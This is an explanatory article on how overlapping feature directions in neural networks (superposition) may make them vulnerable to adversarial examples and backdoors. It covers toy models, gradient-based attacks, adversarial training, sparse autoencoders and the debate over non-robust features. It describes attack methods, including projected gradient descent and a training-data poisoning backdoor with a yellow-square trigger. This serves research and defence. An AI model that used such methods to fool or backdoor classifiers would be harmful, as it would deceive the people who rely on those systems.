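# Polysemantic Overlap as an Attack Surface for Adversarial and Backdoor Inputs

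## What does it mean for two concepts to share a direction?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. It consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds the results, and passes on a single number called its activation. Many networks apply a ReLU to the sum, which replaces it with zero if it is negative. For any one input, the activations of a layer with m neurons form a vector of m numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin in a space with m dimensions. The later layers get all their information about the input from this vector.

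Networks appear to represent far more concepts than their activation spaces have dimensions. The directions for these concepts then overlap, and some researchers suspect that attackers can exploit this overlap.

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for properties that most people would recognise, such as being Python code or being in French, and acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively favours a slightly circular one, in which a feature is whatever a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. Because the term is loosely defined, a claim that two features overlap is only as firm as the claim that they are features.

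How does a vector record a feature? Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed, expressly as speculation, that each feature has a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed recipe of neurons: a lot of neuron 17, a little of neuron 3, minus some of neuron 40. If feature 1 has direction w₁ and is present with strength f₁, and so on for the others, the activation vector is roughly the sum

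h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The classic evidence that concepts are directions comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites days and months as exceptions, because language models represent them on circles, which require two dimensions.

To use a feature, a later layer has to get its value back out of the sum. The simplest way is a dot product: multiply the activation vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. This gives the feature's readout. For directions of length 1, the readout of feature i works out as

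wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summing over every other feature j.

The first term is the value the layer should read. The rest is interference from other features, each of which contributes its strength times the dot product of its direction with wᵢ. For directions of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Two feature directions overlap when their dot product is not zero, so concepts can share a direction to varying degrees. An overlap of 0.3 means that one feature at full strength changes the other's readout by 0.3.

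### More features than dimensions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A layer that stores more than m features must let some of their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) count this as superposition only if some decoder can still recover the features' values to a stated accuracy.

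A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions while keeping each pairwise overlap small, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of different directions is at least d(d − m)/m. This is positive whenever d is greater than m, so the network can spread interference across many pairs but can't eliminate it.

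Sparsity also limits interference. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as accordions are absent from most photographs, and an absent feature causes no interference. If at most k other features are present, each with strength at most 1, and no overlap is larger than μ, the interference on a readout is at most kμ. The network can tolerate this interference when k is small.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. The activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, so a ReLU on h and another on −h recover both values exactly whenever at most one feature is present. If both are present, they cancel and both read as absent. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in 0.01% of inputs, whereas a network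 that used the dimension only for the first feature would miss the second in 1% of inputs. Sharing gives a lower expected error whenever each feature is present less than half the time. The scheme needs the ReLUs because the best purely linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Small networks learn such arrangements through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained one to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. If a feature is absent but both its neighbours are present at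 full strength, its readout is about 0.62 before any filtering. Such inputs are rare when features are this sparse, so they add little to the training loss.

Interference can also be useful. The features in that experiment did not tend to occur together, but features of real text do. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, and the networks gave related words directions that partly align. "December" raises the readout of "Christmas", which usually helps because the two words often appear together. The benefit depends on words occurring together as they did in the training data, and an attacker can supply inputs where they don't.

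### Mixed neurons are not enough

Researchers had noticed neurons that respond to several unrelated things well before anyone measured overlap. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property shared by cats and cars and found none; images optimised to excite the neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. A representation is also called monosemantic, or disentangled, if every unit or direction carries one concept. Monosemantic neurons seem to be the exception.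 According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and only 5,203 of those explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation.

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to represent several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic when the features don't overlap, as an example with just two neurons can show.

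Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, "contains a wheel" and "contains fur". At first each feature has its own neuron, so the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees changes the wheel direction to (0.71, 0.71) and the fur direction to (−0.71, 0.71). Each feature now affects both neurons, so each neuron looks mixed when inspected alone. But the directions are still at right angles. For a photograph with fur and no wheel, the wheel readout is 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71, which is zero, and it stays zero however strong the fur feature is. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates, while overlap is a property of the feature directions that no rotation changes.

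Neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation is that a neuron that responds to several features can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single feature. Suppose a network with one on-off neuron must predict the next word, and four mutually exclusive features each call for a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts the right word in that case and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

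A list of polysemantic neurons is of little use to an attacker. An attack on overlap needs two feature directions that are not at right angles, and a real network does not come with a list of its feature directions.

### Estimating a network's features

Researchers who already have a property in mind usually use a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the property from the network's activations. To find features that nobody has named in advance, they most often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

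An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder multiplies an activation vector h by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a ReLU to produce a list of coefficients z₁, z₂, …, usually much longer than h. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the dᵢ are the directions in the dictionary and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty drives most coefficients to zero, so each sum uses only a few directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries.

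Shi and colleagues call a dictionary entry a "latent" and keep the word "feature" for what the network itself represents. The distinction is justified because an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations with few active latents, and it can do so with the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and most rare, with exactly 3,200 latents per SAE. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth 43%, nearly all of them the common ones. On real language models, SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. An SAE may also split one feature among several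 latents, so two latents with overlapping directions may be two pieces of the same feature.

### Attacks, defences and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a network gets it wrong but a person would not. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the field, shows a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a faint pattern is added.

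The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the yardstick for both attack and defence. The attacker first fixes how much change to allow, for instance at most ε in the brightness of any pixel. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss L, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input x to raise it:

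xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and these steps repeat until the loss stops rising. A single large step is often enough; *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced that version and used it to change an image classifier's answer with an imperceptible perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted the repeated version from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached nearly the same loss each time, which led them to conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. The method needs the network's weights. An attacker without them can run it on a different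 network and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that the same input also fools the target.

In adversarial training, the defender runs the attack on the current examples at each step, then updates the weights on the altered examples with their correct labels. Formally, the defender chooses weights to minimise the loss that the attacker maximises by altering the inputs. This makes classifiers more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 46% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tallied 186 adversarially trained classifiers published up to 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 reached 75.28% accuracy against a standard set of attacks that could shift each pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255. It scored 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with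 99.5% for the best classifier without adversarial training.

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds to the training data some photographs of dogs with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled "cat". If the plan works, the finished network recognises ordinary dogs and passes its tests, but calls any dog with a yellow square a cat. The attacker created this weakness in advance and knows what triggers it, whereas someone making an adversarial example searches a finished network for a weakness that nobody intended.

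Both kinds of attack succeed because some input produces activations that lead later layers to the output the attacker wants. The pentagon shows how overlap alone could cause this: when two features are present, a third that is absent can still have more than half its full readout. Elhage and colleagues suspected a link between superposition and adversarial examples, though a rival account attributes these examples to fragile patterns in the training data. The five-feature toy model cannot establish whether inputs that carry some concepts can make an image classifier or a language model act as if another were present, because the features of those networks are uncertain and their later layers may filter out the error.

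## How can inputs for some concepts switch on another?

A false readout does no harm if the network discards it before using it, and networks can discard small ones. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the output for feature j is

f̂ⱼ = ReLU( fⱼ + Σ (wⱼ · wᵢ) fᵢ + bⱼ ), summing over every other feature i.

The network adds a learned constant, the bias bⱼ, to the readout and then applies a ReLU. A negative bias acts as a threshold. If it is −0.2, any readout of 0.2 or less becomes zero, which removes interference up to that size. The ReLU removes negative interference on an absent feature even without a bias. The bias also subtracts 0.2 from the readout of a feature that is present, so a feature weaker than 0.2 is lost. Trained networks partly compensate by lengthening their feature directions slightly.

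The filter works well on ordinary sparse inputs because the total interference usually stays under the threshold. But the bias is fixed, while the total interference depends on the input. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can choose which features to activate so that their contributions to one readout all have the same sign and together exceed the bias.

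### Two features that read as a third

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Its five features are numbered in order around the shape. Neighbours overlap by about 0.31, as before, and all other pairs by cos 144°, about −0.81. A bias of −0.31 just cancels the interference that one feature at full strength causes in its neighbours' readouts. The table shows each readout before and after the bias and ReLU, first with only feature 1 present and then with features 1 and 3.

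| Feature | Readout, only 1 present | Output | Readout, 1 and 3 present | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network identifies it correctly, though at reduced strength. When features 1 and 3 are both present, each lowers the other's readout to 0.19, below the threshold, and both raise the readout of feature 2, which lies between them. The output then contains only feature 2, which is absent from the input.

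Feature 3 does not need to be at full strength to switch on feature 2. If feature 1 stays at 1 and feature 3 rises from zero, feature 2 begins to register almost at once, because the bias exceeds feature 1's contribution to feature 2 by only about 0.001. Once feature 3 passes 0.62, the output for feature 2 is larger than the output for feature 1. Feature 3 never registers. Some combinations are harmless. Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, so each raises the other's readout to 1.31, the bias brings both back to 1.00, and the other three stay at zero. Of the ten possible pairs at full strength, the five neighbouring ones come out right and the other five fail.

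Even a cleverer filter could not distinguish features 1 and 3 together from feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. Because w₁ + w₃ equals 0.618 w₂, both inputs produce identical activations, and the later layers receive nothing else. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a collision with colours. If red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a dark red and a medium salmon produce the same vector, because the green and blue in the salmon cancel part of its red. Shi and colleagues note that, with the same three directions, all three features at equal strength cancel completely and produce the same vector as an empty input.

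### Many small changes

An adversarial example usually makes a change too small to switch on a whole feature, but small changes to many features can add up. Suppose 99 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.2, some positively and some negatively. If an attacker raises those with positive overlap and lowers those with negative overlap by 0.01 each, the readout of feature j rises by 99 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.2, although no feature has changed by more than 0.01.

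How far can such an attack go? Let the matrix W have the d feature directions as its columns, each of length 1 in m dimensions. Let δ be the list of changes to the features, and let r be its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. The activation vector changes by Wδ, so the readout of feature j changes by

wⱼ · (Wδ) = (Wᵀwⱼ) · δ.

The vector Wᵀwⱼ lists the overlaps of feature j with every feature, including the overlap of 1 with itself. For a given length r, the dot product is largest when δ is proportional to this list, and its value is then r times the length of the list. If the directions spread evenly through the space, WWᵀ equals d/m times the identity matrix. Mathematicians call this arrangement a tight frame, and the pentagon is an example. The length of the list then follows from

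‖Wᵀwⱼ‖² = wⱼᵀ(WWᵀ)wⱼ = d/m,

so the attacker can move the readout by at most r√(d/m). Without overlap, the list has a single nonzero entry, the 1 for feature j itself, and the limit is r.

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, a change of length r can move feature j's readout by at most r√5, about 2.2 times as much as without overlap. The best attack changes feature j by 0.45r, and the other 1.79r comes through overlaps with other features. An attacker who leaves feature j alone can still move its readout by 2r. A random change of the same length typically moves it by about 0.22r, a tenth of the maximum, so a network can tolerate considerable random noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberately chosen change.

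Gorton and Lewis describe the cumulative effect as arbitrarily large, subject to the attacker's budget. In a tight frame, the effect is at most r√(d/m), so for a given budget, doubling this maximum requires four times as many features per dimension.

The pentagon and the square-root formula are illustrations, not measurements of a real network. The formula leaves out the bias and the ReLU, which would zero out a small shift in the readout of an absent feature. It also assumes that the attacker can set the change to each feature directly. Someone attacking an image classifier changes pixels, and a small change to the pixels may be unable to produce the required pattern of feature changes, or may change the features much more. The comparison also makes the network without overlap look better than it is, because that network can represent only 20 of the 100 features.

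### Attacks on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on their toy networks, whose features are known exactly. They varied the sparsity of the training data, which changed the amount of superposition. Each attack could change the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. They first tried to find attacks by gradient descent, but this worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, and a ReLU stuck at zero has no gradient. So they calculated the attacks directly. For each feature, they took the change proportional to its list of overlaps, which is the best attack on a linear readout, and then kept the one that most damaged the network's output.

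Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, compared with a network without superposition, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This is consistent with the linear calculation, in which the square of the largest shift in one readout is r² times the number of features per dimension, d/m. The agreement is only suggestive, because the toy network's loss sums errors over all its outputs, each with its own bias and ReLU.

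Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. They also tried a more standard attack, adding a little noise to get around the inactive ReLUs and then taking one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They did not explain the dip, but it suggests that the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

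Both experiments varied superposition by varying sparsity, so the networks with more overlap also received sparser inputs. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this problem but argue that sparsity should work against their finding, since sparse inputs activate fewer ReLUs and leave attacks fewer paths through the network. That is plausible, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of overlap from that of sparsity.

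The toy experiments show that overlap can make a network vulnerable when the attacker controls the features directly. Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much overlap contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that compelling theories explain these examples without superposition.

### Why training leaves the weakness in place

Even if features 1 and 3 together produce a plainly wrong answer, training may not correct it, because such pairs are rare in sparse data and add little to the average loss. Suppose each of the pentagon's features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. About 20% of inputs then contain exactly one feature, and about 1% contain exactly two that are not neighbours. As with two features in one dimension, sharing still gives the lower average error.

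Failing pairs become less common relative to single features as features become rarer. If each feature is present with probability p, the ratio of failing pairs to single features is p/(1 − p), which is 1 to 19 at 5% and 1 to 99 at 1%. Elhage and colleagues derive the general version by splitting the loss into terms for inputs with no features, one feature, two features and so on. As sparsity increases, the terms for zero and one feature dominate. In the one-feature term, negative interference on the absent features adds no loss because the ReLU removes it, and a negative bias allows small positive interference to be removed too. Training therefore favours directions that work for one feature at a time, and only weakly penalises failures that require several.

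More data does not necessarily help either. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition can remain the best solution even with unlimited data, as long as the data is sparse. If two features never appear together in ordinary data, adding more of it will not provide examples of the pair.

Training can even concentrate the overlap between features that rarely appear together. In another of their experiments, a network with ten dimensions had to store 20 features in two groups of ten, and the features within a group always appeared together. The network learned nearly perpendicular directions within each group, and the overlap fell between the groups. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions. If one group were fur, ears and eyes and the other were corners, windows and doors, ordinary photographs of animals or of buildings would cause little interference. An attacker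 could cause more by adding traces of the building features to a photograph of a dog.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the same argument about combinations that natural data never produces. They report that attacks on small classifiers come close to the best attacks the overlaps allow. Gorton and Lewis argue that ordinary training reduces average interference, while an attacker looks for the maximum. They present this as an intuition rather than a derivation, since no training procedure measures interference directly.

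### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Interference can be much larger in the worst case than on average, even when every individual overlap is small. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in size. If 25 features are present at full strength and their overlaps with feature j have random signs, most of the interference cancels, leaving a total of typically about √25 × 0.1, or 0.5. If someone instead picks 25 features that each overlap with j by +0.1, the total is 2.5. Choosing the features this way makes interference grow in proportion to the number of active features rather than its square root.

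Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse this for layers like those in the toy network, where each feature is either present or absent. If the feature directions are well spread across m dimensions, the layer can identify the right features for almost all inputs with up to about m features present, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If it has to succeed on every input, the limit falls to roughly √m, which is 64 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. These are orders of magnitude and the constants matter, but the gap between the two limits widens as layers grow.

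Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find a similar gap for layers that compute with their features. Their example is a layer with random feature directions that must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. If k of the d features are active and chosen at random, the layer needs a width of order k log d. If an adversary picks the k features after seeing the directions, the required width rises to order k² log d. Altering the activation vector directly is easier still for an adversary, because the vector has a length of about √k and a change of length about 1 in the right direction is enough to make one output wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that a guarantee tested on random inputs describes typical use and should not be mistaken for robustness.

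Their simulations also show that random tests can miss rare failures. In one extreme setting, with 1,024 active features and an astronomically large number of possible ones, all 4,096 random trials were entirely correct. The calculated average was still about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ wrong outputs per trial, because extremely rare cases produce enormous numbers of errors at once. No real network has that many features, but a sample of ordinary inputs can miss rare failures in a smaller network too.

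### What compressed sensing does and doesn't guarantee

Compressed sensing is the mathematical study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. It is one of the reasons researchers find superposition plausible. Gorton and Lewis say it doesn't guarantee that a network can always recover its features, because the theory guarantees recovery only under random conditions, not adversarial ones.

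As *Topics in Compressed Sensing* (2009) recounts, Candès and Tao proved that a method called basis pursuit recovers every sufficiently sparse vector exactly if the measurement matrix satisfies the "restricted isometry condition". Roughly, this condition requires the matrix to nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the vector. In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candès, Romberg and Tao extended the result to noisy measurements and showed that the error is at most proportional to the noise. A small change spread over many features would count as noise of this kind, so basis pursuit would limit the damage.

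Basis pursuit searches through all the combinations of features that fit the activation vector and picks the one with the smallest total strength. A network layer only multiplies by a fixed matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of decoders, a single linear map needs nearly k² dimensions to read any combination of k features to a fixed accuracy, while basis pursuit needs about k, in both cases up to logarithmic factors. Part of the weakness to chosen inputs thus comes from the layer's simpler method of reading features.

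The theorems also assume that the input is sparse enough for the directions in question, and an attacker need not keep it sparse. In the pentagon, two active features are already too many. Given the activation vector for features 1 and 3, even basis pursuit would return feature 2, because feature 2 produces the same vector with a total strength of 0.62, compared with 2 for the original pair. Applying any of these guarantees to a trained network would also require showing that its feature directions satisfy the condition, which they may not, even if they are well separated.

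### From one layer to the next

Gorton and Lewis argue that the vulnerability compounds across the layers of a deep network. False activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can cause further interference. If each layer multiplied the attacker's change by 2.2, three layers would multiply it by about 11. But this would require the errors leaving each layer to match the worst pattern for the next, and the attacker controls only the input to the first. The factor of 11 is an upper bound under a linear approximation, and the amplification in real networks may be far smaller.

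Errors can also shrink between layers. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) designs networks whose features are either 0 or 1 and which round their values between layers. As long as every value that should be 1 is at least 3/4 and every value that should be 0 is at most 1/4, rounding restores the exact values, so noise never accumulates, however many layers there are. This is a property of their construction, in which a designer can check each layer and redo it if it fails. Ordinary training includes no such check, and a ReLU removes readouts below the threshold but passes on whatever lies above it without rounding.

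Rounding also increases any error large enough to cross the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the pentagon's readouts of 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19 for features 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1 and 0. The next layer then receives feature 2 at full strength, with no trace of features 1 and 3, which produced it.

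## Is the fault in the data's features or in how the network stores them?

Overlap is the newer of two explanations for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the older one, which traces the weakness to the training data. On this account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but people do not notice. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then reverse the faint patterns with changes too small to see. This could happen even in a network without overlap, where all feature directions are at right angles.

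### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly than interpretability researchers do. Their features are functions f that turn an input x into a number, whether or not any network computes them, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. In a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

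E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that the attacker's budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second however small γ is.

An invented example shows how a feature can be very useful but not at all robust. Cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1, and each photograph has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel is on average 0.02 brighter in cat photographs and 0.02 darker in dog photographs, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The sum of all the pixels is then about +200 for a cat and −200 for a dog, give or take 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who darkens every pixel of a cat photograph by 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the noise's standard deviation,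 lowers the sum by 400, and the sign is now wrong 97.7% of the time. After rescaling, E[ y · f(x) ] is 0.89 without the attack and −0.89 with it. Small changes add up across pixels within the readout of a single feature, much as they did across overlapping features.

Ilyas and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly, in which the examples of two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. The best classifier relies heavily on directions in which examples of the same class hardly vary, because even a small difference there is informative. The attacker can make changes up to a fixed length in any direction, so these sensitive directions are the easiest to attack. For a given total variance, the attacker can increase the loss least when the data vary equally in all directions.

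### Training on altered photographs

Nobody can list the features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. To build their "robust" dataset, they started with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its activations in the network's next-to-last layer nearly matched those of the training image. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The features the robust network uses should therefore match the label, while anything left over from the randomly chosen image should be unrelated to it. As a control, they built a "non-robust" dataset the same way from an ordinarily trained network.

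They then trained new networks and attacked them with perturbations of limited length. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks up to length 0.25 | Attacks up to length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
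| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the data must contribute to the weakness. But this robustness is limited. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that could shift each pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The network trained on the robust dataset got 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

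In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on images that look mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. The perturbations had a length of at most 0.5, or about two brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly. They chose the wrong class at random in one version and used the next class on the list in the other, so that dogs were labelled "frog" and cats "deer". Networks trained only on these images classified ordinary test photographs correctly 63.3% of the time with the random labels and 43.7% with the shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

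The argument is clearest with the shifted labels. A network that learned from what people see in these images would call dogs frogs and fail on the test photographs. Only the perturbation connects the picture of a dog with the label "frog". If the perturbation only exploited a quirk of the first network, the second network might learn to recognise the resulting pattern, but it would still fail on the test photographs because real frogs would not have that pattern. The second network often succeeds, so the perturbation must contain something that real frogs also have.

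A control experiment supports this reasoning. Ilyas and colleagues also made the shifted dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under such small perturbations. A new network trained on this version gave the true label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%, as expected if it had learned from the visible content.

On the data account, an attack on one network also works on others because networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when they were trained in the ordinary way.

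### Does the accuracy come from the perturbations?

The online journal Distill published six invited comments on these results, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt relabelled datasets and reproduced the effect, so the dispute was over what it meant.

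The perturbations may have contained weak traces of robust features. With random labels, an image's visible features start out unrelated to its label, but an attack towards "frog" may make the image very slightly more froglike in ways a person could in principle see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier restricted to ten features that he could prove were robust. The classifier reached 23.5% on real photographs when trained on the random-label images, so leakage explains part of the 63.3%. When trained on the shifted-label images, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. The 43.7% from the shifted labels is the stronger evidence because the visible features of those images point to the wrong answer.

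Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on those images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Another network, trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled, learned to read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace explains these results as distillation, in which the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them and the new network recovers part of that information.

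In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that a network's features are passed on, but rejected the objection because this would not help on real photographs unless those features were useful there. They also suggested that an early network might call a horse on a green background a frog because green often goes with frogs. That label is wrong, but it follows visible evidence in the photograph. The shifted labels go against such evidence, so Wallace's result does not explain away the results of training on them. It does show that good accuracy after training on wrong labels is not enough to identify a non-robust feature.

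### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry no such signal. His attack searches for an image x that minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

Nakkiran's attack objective has two terms. The first pushes the target network f towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, on the true class y. The resulting inputs should exploit only what is peculiar to f. Nakkiran then trained new networks on shifted-label datasets made with standard attacks and with his own, limiting either the change to each pixel or the total length of the perturbation.

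| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a fresh network | Accuracy on true labels after relabelled training | Match with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixel limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, pixel limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, length limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attacks fool the target almost every time but rarely transfer to other classifiers, and networks trained on them learn to match the visible content to the shifted labels. He calls these attacks "bugs", meaning faults of one classifier that do not reflect any useful pattern in the data.

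Networks trained on images made by the standard attack with a pixel limit matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones, 40.4% against 23.7%. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse, with 16.2% for the shifted labels and 43.7% for the true ones, which Engstrom and colleagues took as a sign that networks can favour non-robust features over robust ones. That preference evidently depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

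Nakkiran also built a dataset that a network can classify without relying on fragile patterns. Its images are all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network stopped after one pass through the data was robust, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

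He also objected that the definition of non-robust features is too permissive. For any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust function that agrees with it on all the real data and differs only on nearby altered images. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset from the fact that it has them.

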